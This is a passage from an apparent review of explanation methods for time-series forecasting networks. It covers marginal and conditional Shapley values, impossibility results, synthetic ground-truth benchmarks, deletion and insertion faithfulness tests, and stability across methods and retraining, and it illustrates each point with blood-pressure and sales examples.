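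The second condition also rules out too much. If x1 and x2 are always equal, neither adds anything once the other is known. Taken literally, the condition gives both readings a score of zero, even though the forecast rises and falls with them. The preprint nevertheless draws an arrow from x2 to the forecast in this case. It proposes storing scores in a grid with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and lag, but does not explain how to compute entries that meet both conditions.

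### True to the model or true to the data

One reply to the complaint about f3 is that its formula contains x1, so a non-zero score for x1 describes it correctly. If a loose connection makes the monitor record the older reading as 0 while the newer one is 70, f1 still forecasts 70, but f3 forecasts 105. An engineer checking how the forecaster handles faulty sensors needs to know about the −0.5 weight on x1, even though it never matters while the sensors work.

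In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this as a choice between two aims, which correspond to two kinds of Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values fill in unknown inputs with draws from other patients, while conditional ones use only values that fit the known inputs. The next table shows both for a patient with two readings of 70, when the average reading is 80.

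| Forecaster | Forecast | Marginal score, x1 | Marginal score, x2 | Conditional score, x1 | Conditional score, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = x2 | 70 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| f3 = 1.5 × x2 − 0.5 × x1 | 70 | +5 | −15 | −5 | −5 |
| x1 alone | 70 | −10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The marginal scores correctly distinguish the three formulas, but computing them requires pairs such as 70 and 80, which never occur. The conditional scores avoid such pairs and so meet the preprint's first condition. However, they cannot distinguish the formulas, and they give half the credit to a reading that f1 never uses.

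Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a patient's true measurements, which depend on one another, from the numbers fed into the program, which anyone can change one at a time. Marginal scores describe how the program responds to such changes. They also point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated these with marginal ones. A chart labelled "SHAP" may therefore show either kind of score. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add that the various definitions give very different results, which makes the proof of uniqueness "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one definition. The *shapr* software (2025) computes the conditional version for many kinds of model, including time series models with several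 forecast horizons.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Their evidence comes from linear models of tabular data, so it is indirect for deep forecasters:

- They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores. This is close to true by construction, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change that results from setting an input to its average.
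- They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores found more of the 40, because they spread credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones.
- They predicted death within five years for 25,535 people without using body mass index. Its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was not. They suggest that conditional scores could reveal when a model relies on a forbidden input through others that correlate with it.

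*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) compared marginal and conditional scores on deep networks that predict survival from a patient's past visits. On data from a liver disease trial, marginal scores for the network Dynamic-DeepHit gave all the credit to the last visit, while conditional scores gave more to earlier ones. The researchers caution that the marginal result may reflect a bias towards recent data. But Dynamic-DeepHit feeds the last measurement directly into the layers that make the prediction, alongside a summary of the history, so the last visit may really have dominated the prediction.

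Results were mixed on artificial data, where the scores could be checked against reference scores. For a second network, DySurv, the conditional scores had half the error of the marginal ones (0.0032 against 0.0064). For Dynamic-DeepHit, they had twice the error (0.0273 against 0.0135), about as much as random scores had. Conditional scores need a second model of how each visit depends on the previous one. The study used a linear model for this, and any error in that model carries over into the explanation.

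### Rankings that change after retraining

Marginal scores can describe one trained network correctly but be a poor guide to its next version. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it never reports a tie. To see why, suppose one training run produces a forecaster that relies more on x1 and another produces one that relies more on x2. A faithful ranking without ties must put x1 first for the first forecaster and x2 first for the second, so it is not stable. A computer has checked the core of the proof in the proof language Lean.

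The theorem assumes that retraining can produce both kinds of forecaster, and this assumption has to be checked for each network and data set. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They give the example of a credit model that uses two strongly correlated inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that income was the main reason after one training run, and that the debt ratio was the main reason after another, even though the data and design were the same.

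They suggest training at least 25 models, averaging the scores and reporting ties. This makes the ranking more stable, but the average describes a collection of models, and a hospital or bank uses only one. Another option is to score correlated inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that even one group of correlated inputs can make ordinary attribution fail for very simple functions, and that scoring inputs in groups can avoid the problem. In the table above, the scores for x1 and x2 add up to −10 in every row, under both definitions, so a clinician could safely conclude that low recent pressure lowered the forecast by 10 mmHg without knowing which reading was responsible.

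### What scores cannot predict about changed inputs

People often want to know how a forecast would change if a measurement were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer this, and autocorrelation is not the cause.

An additive forecaster, which sums one curve per input, shows why. Suppose the curve for heart rate averages zero over all patients and lowers the pressure forecast by 3 mmHg at 105 beats per minute. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values both subtract a baseline value from the curve's height at 105, so if that value is zero, both give a score of −3. At 110 beats per minute, the curve could have fallen further to −3.5 or risen to −2. The score at 105 is −3 in both cases, so it cannot show whether a faster heart rate would lower the forecast or raise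 it.

The theorem makes this general, under three assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the forecast minus the baseline, and linear, so adding two models together adds their scores. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend in different ways near the patient's measurements. Neural networks easily meet this assumption.
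- The question is about a change of some definite size, such as five beats per minute.

Under these assumptions, no rule for inferring the answer from the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise a rising forecast at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for recognising a falling one is at most 20%. This worst-case result shows that completeness and linearity, the properties researchers usually cite in favour of these methods, do not prevent misleading scores. It does not show that scores mislead about most trained networks.

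The theorem does not apply in several cases. In a linear forecaster, dividing a score by the measurement's distance from average recovers the weight, which predicts the effect of any change. In the earlier linear example, heart rate scored −3.0 at 30 beats above average, so each extra beat lowers the forecast by 0.1. For very small changes, the gradient correctly shows whether the forecast will rise or fall. For larger ones, a user can rerun the network with a heart rate of 110 and see how the forecast changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once someone has decided exactly what they want to know.

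The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values, but they do not help answer this question. They give f1 and f3 identical scores, even though the two forecasters respond differently when only the older reading changes. If that reading rises from 70 to 80, f1 still forecasts 70, while f3 forecasts 65.

### Attribution and cause

Even rerunning the network with a changed heart rate does not show how a patient would respond to that change. Janzing and colleagues stress that the inputs cause the program's output, but that this does not show what causes what outside the program.

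Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which correct scores suggest an absurd treatment. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (with diabetes) + noise,

where 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the test shows 125 mg/dL. It follows from the formula that the probability of diabetes is 91% if breakfast contained 25 g of carbohydrates, 15% if it contained 50 g and 0.3% if it contained 75 g. A large breakfast explains the high glucose, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. An accurate model has to use breakfast in this way, and a faithful explanation will give a large breakfast a negative score. Nobody should conclude that eating more prevents diabetes.

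The opposite error is to conclude from a score of zero that a feature has no effect. Suppose that staff promptly treat every patient whose blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and that 10% of these patients later have kidney injury, the same share as among everyone else. Low pressure then does not help predict injury, so a forecaster trained on these records can ignore it, and a faithful explanation would give it a score of zero. But the records contain no untreated patients with low pressure, so they cannot show that it is harmless. If the hospital stopped treating low pressure because of this score, injuries could rise.

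The order of events in a time series rules out some mistakes, because a later measurement cannot cause an earlier one, but it does not rule out a common cause. Internal bleeding can speed up the heart now and lower blood pressure ten minutes later, so heart rate helps to forecast pressure even if slowing the heart would do nothing for the bleeding. Economic forecasts have the same problem. García-García and colleagues describe a model that predicts more crime where there are more police, because cities send police to places with high crime. They warn that cutting police numbers because of that pattern would be a disastrous error.

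Some versions of Shapley values do account for causes. Martin and Haufe's method gives breakfast a score of zero because it uses a diagram in which breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose but not each other. Causal Shapley values, which García-García and colleagues describe and shapr can compute, can credit a tax cut for the spending that follows from higher disposable income. All these methods need someone to supply the causal diagram, or enough assumptions to infer one. Martin and Haufe argue that the diagram generally cannot be inferred from observations alone, and a trained network contains only what it learned from observations. Researchers need a randomised trial to find out whether changing a vital sign would change a patient's outcome, or a study of past patients with defensible assumptions about why some were treated and others were not.

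## Tests on artificial series where the right explanation is known

The mathematical results show that attribution scores can mislead, but not how often they do so for trained networks. To find out, researchers generate artificial series, choosing which variables and times matter, then train a network on them and compare the explanations of its output with the known answer. Most of these tests use classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about forecasters, but a few recent ones use forecasters.

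If the right explanation is a list of relevant measurements, the usual scores are precision and recall. Suppose 10 of 100 measurements are relevant, and an explanation highlights 20, including 8 of the relevant ones. Its precision is 8/20 = 40%, and its recall is 8/10 = 80%. Both depend on how many measurements the explanation highlights, so researchers usually vary the cut-off and report the area under the resulting curve. If the right explanation is a set of contributions, they report the average error.

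### The 2020 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues made the first systematic comparison for series with several variables. Most of their series had 50 variables and 50 time steps, with a background of random noise or a simple process such as a noisy wave. They usually added 1 to a chosen block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, and a network had to tell the classes apart. The block could be large or small, fixed or moving, or limited to a few variables or a few time steps. Combining these designs with seven kinds of background gave 70 data sets.

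They trained two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network (which slides small filters along the series) and a transformer. They then applied ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, and compared them with random scores. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly.

No attribution method was clearly best, and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. Most methods found the right times but not the right variables. If one variable had a high score at some time step, nearly all the others did too. On a hospital ward, such a map might correctly highlight 10:42 but mark temperature and oxygen saturation as well as blood pressure, when only blood pressure mattered. The maps were clearer when the researchers gave the same data to an image network or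 rearranged the data as one long series with a single variable. They could not explain mathematically why combining time and variables causes the confusion.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores times and variables separately:

1. Set every variable at one time step to zero, recompute the attribution map and add up the changes in its scores. The total is that time step's relevance.
2. At each time step whose relevance is above a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and measure its relevance in the same way.
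3. Multiply the two. If a time step has a relevance of 8, and pressure and heart rate have relevances of 3 and 0.5, their final scores are 24 and 4.

With the convolutional network and plain gradients, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. These scores are still low. In the data sets with large blocks, more than 35% of the cells were informative, so cells picked at random would have a precision above 0.35. Rescaling is also slow, because a 50-by-50 series needs 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 extra maps if every time step passes the threshold, although another version needs only 100.

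Ismail and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring cells with new random values and measured how much accuracy dropped. They knew how the data had been generated, so they could keep the altered series realistic. Even so, the methods whose top cells caused the largest drops usually had the lowest precision and recall. A large drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right measurements.

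### Later tests

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated three data sets with the 2020 benchmark's design and found that a linear classifier that ignores the order of the measurements did particularly well on them. They concluded that the data were unsuitable for studying time series. The informative block was always in the same place, so a classifier could add up the cells in that block without detecting a trend or a delay.

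The ranking of methods also varies from test to test. WinIT scored 0.996 on its designers' own test of delayed effects. In *ShapeX* (2025), WinIT's area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.20 on each of two artificial data sets. Integrated gradients, a much older method, scored 0.48 and 0.51 on the same data sets, and the paper's new method scored 0.74 and 0.82. New methods tend to win the tests in the papers that introduce them. Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth* that each study builds its artificial data from scratch, which makes such wins easier. Baer's software offers shared data generators and standard scores.

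Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, tested forecasters on artificial series with four variables, a look-back window of 96 steps and a horizon of 24. Each variable had its own level, a daily cycle and some irrelevant waves. In about half of the cases, they planted an event that changed the future values, which was a six-step pulse in one version and a 24-step ramp in another. In a third version, they added a weaker, noisy copy of the pulse elsewhere as a decoy. The table gives the chance that a relevant measurement outranks an irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5.

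| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse and decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast (built-in) | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp (built-in) | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |
| Temporal fusion transformer (built-in) | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |
| Random scores | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

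IB-Forecast, the researchers' own network, selects a small part of the window and bases its forecast on that part plus the series' usual level, scale and cycle. PatchDecomp adds up one contribution from each stretch of the series. The three post-hoc methods, occlusion, integrated gradients and Dynamask, explain IB-Forecast. Occlusion, the simplest, replaces one stretch at a time and measures how much the forecast changes. It beat the other two.

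The temporal fusion transformer's weights did barely better than guessing, although Zheng and colleagues used a simplified version of that network. They also designed the series to match the structure of IB-Forecast, which gives that method an advantage. Even so, IB-Forecast highlighted many irrelevant measurements, and its average precision on the pulse was 0.47, compared with 0.71 for occlusion. Every method except the temporal fusion transformer did worst on the ramp, which most resembles a slow fall in blood pressure.

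### SHAPformer

The most detailed test of a forecaster is Hertel and colleagues' study of SHAPformer, published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. SHAPformer hides an input by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which avoids inventing a replacement value. The input's weight becomes exactly zero, so nothing from it reaches the forecast. In the earlier attention example, hiding the middle reading would raise the other two weights from 0.090 and 0.665 to 0.119 and 0.881.

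A network trained only on complete data might behave unpredictably when inputs are missing. Each group of inputs therefore has a 50% chance of being hidden during SHAPformer's training, so the network learns to forecast from the rest. It uses one week of hourly data to forecast the next. Each past day of electricity load is one group, and each other variable, such as temperature or holidays, has its own group. The 14 groups have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, few enough to run the network on all of them. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the groups but do not show which hour of a day mattered. By comparison, PermutationSHAP needs almost 4.4 million runs to estimate Shapley values for a single load forecast.

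The researchers generated 120,000 artificial load series with daily and weekly patterns, holidays, a seasonal effect, a temperature-like multiplier and two irrelevant noise variables. They obtained the right explanation by applying PermutationSHAP to the program that generated the data. Whenever PermutationSHAP hid an input, they drew 1,000 new values for it that were consistent with the visible inputs. An input's importance is its percentage of the total size of all scores, and the importance error is the average difference from the true percentage.

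| Method | Importance error (points) | Error in individual explanations | Variation between training runs, load (points) | Variation between training runs, price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.049 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.056 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Temporal fusion transformer weights | 8.04 | – | 5.57 | 5.39 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

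SHAPformer had by far the smallest errors. On real electricity data, however, where each network was trained five times, its importance scores varied two to four times as much between training runs as WindowSHAP's. SHAPformer is very fast on real load and price forecasts but slower than WindowSHAP on the artificial data. Training it on the artificial data took 10.6 hours, compared with 0.9 hours for an ordinary transformer.

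On the artificial data, the forecast error was 0.060 for SHAPformer and 0.059 for both the ordinary transformer and the temporal fusion transformer. The temporal fusion transformer's weights were a poor guide to what mattered, even though neither of the other two models forecast more accurately.

The comparison with the other SHAP methods is not entirely fair, because they explained the ordinary transformer, a different network that may have learned different patterns. The "right" scores are also conditional Shapley values, which account for dependencies between inputs, while KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP estimate marginal ones. For the earlier forecaster f1, which used only the newer of two equal blood-pressure readings, the marginal scores give that reading 100% of the importance, and the conditional scores give it 50%. Measured against the conditional scores, the correct marginal scores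 would have an importance error of 50 points.

Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer is true both to the model and to the data. The artificial test supports the claim about the data, but the claim about the model is doubtful. When the newer reading is hidden, SHAPformer can use the older one instead, as it learned to do in training. The score then credits the older reading even if the network does not use it when both are available. The score correctly shows how the forecast changes when information is withheld, but it could still mislead an engineer who wants to know what happens when the older sensor fails.

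On the real load data, SHAPformer's most important input was past load, while the SHAP scores for the ordinary transformer gave more weight to the hour and the day of the week. Each explanation may be correct for its own network, because a week's load can be forecast quite well from either the previous week's load or the calendar.

### Errors by the network and errors by the explanation

In most of these tests, the known answer describes how the data were made, but a faithful explanation has to describe what the network does with them. A poor score may therefore result from a flaw in either the explanation or the model, as Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

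A highly accurate network can ignore most of the relevant measurements. In the data sets that Serramazza and colleagues generated, the informative block had 100 cells. Suppose each cell is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of any 16 of these cells averages +16 or −16 with a standard deviation of 4, so its sign gives the right class 99.997% of the time. If a network used only those 16 cells, a perfectly faithful explanation would identify only 16 of the 100 informative cells, a recall of 16%. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features planted in artificial data.

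The decoy test shows how much the network can affect the score. IB-Forecast has a training setting that controls how strictly the network must limit what it reads. At the stricter setting, its explanations scored 0.85 to 0.88. At a looser one, the network read the decoy, and the score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. The explanation correctly showed what the network was reading in both cases, so the low score came from the forecaster's behaviour rather than an error in the explanation. The test would therefore penalise an explanation for revealing that a forecaster relied on a decoy, which a hospital would want to know.

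SHAPformer's result has the same ambiguity. Its scores understated the importance of the month, whose effect in the generator was small and comparable to the noise. The network may never have learned this effect, in which case a low score would be faithful to the network.

One solution is to measure how much each part of the input affects the trained model's output, and to treat that as the correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used computer-drawn birds and turned each outline into a series of distances from the centre. They then removed a part, such as the wings, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, but this matters less here because the measured effects include its mistakes.

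RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and measures the effect, scored highest, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. LIME scored 0.44 and KernelSHAP only 0.007, possibly because KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 steps as a separate input.

This design still depends on a definition of importance. In the earlier bleeding example, removing either the low pressure or the fast heart rate cancels the whole extra drop of 6 mmHg, while Shapley values assign 3 mmHg to each. A test that defines importance by removing one part at a time will count the Shapley values as wrong, although this mismatch can hardly explain a score as low as 0.007.

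Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanations on models simple enough to read, such as linear formulas. This shows whether an error comes from the model or the explanation, but a method that works on a short formula may still fail on a deep network.

### What artificial series leave out

Artificial series are simple partly by design. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) places a single short pattern in random noise so that nothing else can affect the results. Hospital records are much messier. Staff order some blood tests only when they are worried, so whether a test was done can be as informative as its result. Treatment also changes what follows. Two patients may have the same fall in blood pressure, but one recovers because a doctor gave a drug. The generators used for the 2020 benchmark, for IB-Forecast and for SHAPformer produce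 series with no gaps or treatment.

These tests also generate their training and test data by the same rules. In a market, the relationship between interest rates and share prices may reverse after a crisis, and a network trained on earlier data will still rely on the old relationship. An investor would especially need a good explanation then, but these tests cannot show whether any method would provide one.

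*Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) tries to make such tests more realistic by adding artificial anomalies to real data. This keeps the irregularities of real series, but the researchers know the right explanation only for the anomalies they added. If the network also responds to something in the real data, nobody can tell whether an explanation that highlights it is correct.

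## Tests on real series where the right explanation is unknown

When a network forecasts that a real patient's blood pressure will fall, nobody knows which measurements led to the forecast. Researchers therefore test explanations by deleting inputs, or by checking whether another method, or the same method after retraining, gives the same ranking. In clinical papers, researchers often check only whether the explanation makes medical sense, which is a much weaker test.

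### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the forecast after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should change faster than it does when the inputs are replaced in random order. An insertion test starts with every input replaced, restores the highest-ranked ones first, and records how quickly the forecast returns to its original value.

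These tests come from work on classifiers, where the usual measure is the drop in the predicted class's score. A forecast of values has no class, so Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, proposed the area over the perturbation curve for regression, or AOPCR. With absolute changes, as in *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups* (2024), it is

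AOPCR = 1 / (W × K) × Σ |ŷ(w) − ŷ(w, k)|,

where ŷ(w, k) is the forecast for horizon w after the test has replaced the k highest-ranked inputs. The sum runs over all W horizons and over k from 1 to K. The original version keeps the sign of each change and scores inputs that raise the forecast separately from those that lower it.

The linear forecaster from the earlier examples predicted 61.0 mmHg for the patient. The current pressure contributed −9.0, heart rate −3.0 and the older pressure reading −1.5. The table shows how the forecast changes as a deletion test replaces these inputs with their averages.

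| Order of removal | One removed | Two removed | All removed | AOPCR (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure now, heart rate, older pressure | 70.0 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.5 |
| Average over all orders | 65.5 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 6.75 |
| Older pressure, heart rate, pressure now | 62.5 | 65.5 | 74.5 | 3.0 |

The score is in the forecast's units. *Sea-Net* (2026) warns that such scores cannot be compared between models whose outputs are on different scales, regardless of how good the rankings are.

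Ozyegen and colleagues also measured the share of inputs that must be removed before the forecast changes by 10% (a lower share is better). In the example, 10% is 6.1 mmHg. Removing one of the three inputs is enough in the first order, but the last order requires removing all three.

They tried both measures on a simple feed-forward network, a recurrent network and boosted trees, which forecast household electricity use and drugstore sales. For the recurrent network, the best explanation method depended on the measure. On the electricity data, SHAP had the better AOPCR, 0.114 against 0.086 for omission, which replaces one input at a time with its long-run average. But the forecast moved by 10% after the removal of 13.0% of inputs in omission's order, compared with 14.1% in SHAP's order and 52.3% in a random order. The AOPCR covered only the top ten of the 1,008 inputs in a window of 168 hours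 and six variables. SHAP may have been better at finding the first ten, and omission at ranking the next hundred.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree even on a single input, and autocorrelation makes this likely. Suppose a model predicts a baseline risk of 10%, adds 70 points if either of the last two blood pressure readings is low, and adds 10 points if heart rate is high. A patient with two low readings and a high heart rate has a predicted risk of 90%. In the deletion test, replacing the latest pressure reading changes nothing because the other reading is still low, while replacing the heart rate lowers the risk to 80%, so an explanation based on heart rate scores better. In the insertion test, restoring the latest pressure reading raises the risk from 10% to 80%, while restoring the heart rate raises it only to 20%, so an explanation based on pressure scores better.

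Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that several accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between criteria must depend on the explanation's purpose. An engineer checking whether one faulty reading could have caused an alarm needs a deletion test, while a doctor asking which evidence was enough for the alarm needs something closer to insertion.

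### What takes the place of a deleted value

Deletion tests and attribution methods both need replacement values, and a test gives an advantage to methods that use the same kind of replacement as it does. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Integrated gradients, occlusion and similar methods give the best possible rankings when the test replaces inputs with zero, but the plain gradient is best when the test adds random noise instead.

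In the blood-pressure formula, the ranking of the inputs depends on how the test changes them. Replacing each input with its average moves the forecast by 9.0 for the current pressure, 3.0 for heart rate and 1.5 for the older pressure. Adding 10 to each input moves it by 6, 1 and 3, respectively. Heart rate comes second in the first test and last in the second, although the model and patient are the same. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that optimises the insertion and deletion scores directly, so a high score for that method shows mainly that the optimisation worked.

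Replacing readings also produces off-distribution inputs, such as an average of 80 mmHg between readings of 66 and 64. The forecast may then change because of the spike rather than because the replaced reading mattered. Comparing with random replacement helps, since that creates spikes too, but the comparison isn't quite fair because random replacements are scattered over the window and create many spikes, while a ranking that favours the latest readings replaces one continuous block.

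Picard and colleagues measured the problem on an image classifier, so their results are indirect evidence about forecasters. The ranking of methods by deletion changed a great deal depending on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. The ranking by insertion was steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the data, because the test starts from an image with none of its original content. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

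Researchers can at least repeat the test with several replacements for the deleted inputs. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a test of a classifier that uses three replacements and reverses the ranking as a further control. Researchers can also retrain the network on data without the deleted inputs, so that it is trained on data with the same gaps, but the result then applies to a different network. Even a careful deletion test may miss what a test with a known answer would find. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* reports that scores from the two kinds of test were only weakly correlated.

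### Results for sales and for a foundation model

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) applied both tests to a convolutional network that forecasts grocery sales for the Ecuadorian chain Corporación Favorita. The network takes 90 days of sales and promotions for one product in one shop and forecasts the next 16 days. Kechyn drew 30 series at random from the 174,685 that the network covers.

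On average, the explanations clearly beat a random order. The gap between the two curves was 0.22 for deletion (p < 0.001) and 0.27 for insertion (p < 0.01), and both gaps stayed similar when Kechyn repeated the calculation with five random seeds. But the gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If they followed a bell curve, the explanation would do worse than a random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Someone ordering stock for one shop therefore cannot tell from the average whether that shop's explanation is better than a random order.

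It is also unclear which explanation passed the test. Kechyn proposes a method that reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order, such as weekly pattern, trend and promotion, and credits each group with the change it causes in the forecast. These contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and its baseline, but they would do so in any order, and the order affects how much credit each group gets. The test, however, ranked individual positions and used a random SHAP background, which the group method does not need, so the results seem to support the SHAP scores rather than the proposed method.

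In 40 series with a fair mix of promotion and ordinary days, the median ratio of scores on promotion days to scores on other days was 1.02, lower than a shopkeeper would expect. Only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. This is believable, because adding promotions to the network had barely improved its forecasts (the error fell from 0.6137 to 0.6102).

Li and colleagues tested NVExplain on the foundation model MOMENT by replacing the highest-ranked lags with the data set's average. A horizon passed if this changed its forecast by at least a set share of its value, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags did. The table gives the percentage of the 72 horizons that passed.

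| Explanation | Electricity transformers | Exchange rates | Influenza-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, first stage | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain with second stage | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random scores | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

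Attention weights did worse than random scores on two data sets. The second stage of NVExplain, which fits a small linear formula for each horizon, nearly matched the first stage's pass rate on the transformer data but fell 17 to 29 points below it on the other data sets. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to forecasts that are too non-linear for such a formula. The drop matters for users of online services, who may be able to run only the second stage.

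The first stage's high pass rates may be weak evidence for the method. Under the published formula, each lag's score is the sum of the network's internal jumps since that lag, so the oldest lag would rank first in every forecast. In the paper's example chart, however, recent lags score highest. A cumulative score ranks the readings by age in either direction, whatever the data, so the test may mainly show that MOMENT relies on the latest values. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with a simple ranking by recency, which might well have matched it.

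### Agreement between methods and between training runs

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of models that predict whether an adult on an Australian hospital ward will trigger an emergency alert within eight hours. The inputs were vital signs and summaries such as a minimum or a slope, so the study gives indirect evidence about networks that read a whole series. The models were logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. The researchers explained the trees with SHAP, and the network with SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the prediction back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

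For correctly predicted alerts, the methods agreed on the most important input in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20%, even ignoring order, and on the top three in less than 3%. For a second set of models, which predicted children's readmission within 30 days, they agreed on the top input in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. A bedside display that lists three reasons would therefore nearly always show a different set if the hospital changed its explanation method.

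Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the trees and the network are different models and may use different inputs. Vital signs also move together, so two lists with different entries may reflect the same deterioration. For this reason, the clinician on the team advised against comparing the exact order of the top inputs. Disagreement about whether an input raises or lowers the prediction is harder to justify. SHAP scores for the trees and the network had the same sign for 99% of top inputs but only 58% of all inputs, where random signs would match 50% of the time.

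Brankovic and colleagues trained each model five times. SHAP's rankings over all patients changed little between runs, while those from deep Taylor decomposition were the least consistent. Even when the ranking over thousands of patients is stable, the explanation for one patient can change. The instability that Caraker and colleagues proved for correlated inputs also applies to vital signs.

A patient's explanation should also stay consistent when a new reading arrives and moves every earlier reading one place back in the window. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, imitated this by placing the same stretch of data at three positions in a larger frame of random noise and comparing the rankings within that stretch using Kendall's τ. On power-demand data, the average τ was between 0.85 and 0.94 for a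 recurrent network, depending on the attribution method, between 0.06 and 0.48 for a convolutional one, and between −0.05 and 0.04 for a transformer, whose rankings were thus unrelated from one position to the next. These models were classifiers, and part of the change may come from the noise around the data, but a monitor that refreshes every fifteen seconds would need much more consistent rankings than the transformer's.

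Slight noise in the measurements is another source of change. Li and colleagues added some to MOMENT's input and measured how far its embedding moved relative to the size of the noise. The ratio was 0.37 for the transformer data and below 0.02 for the other three sets. NVExplain still had its best pass rate on the transformer data, so stability and faithfulness do not have to go together. A chart that always gave the latest reading the highest score would be perfectly stable, but it would be unfaithful whenever the model relied more on other readings.

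### Why a sensible reason does not validate a model

A common argument in clinical papers is that the model has learned real medicine because the explanation ranks lactate and blood pressure highest, and doctors know that both matter in sepsis. Brankovic and colleagues use a milder version, counting agreement with clinical experts as one criterion for a trustworthy explanation.

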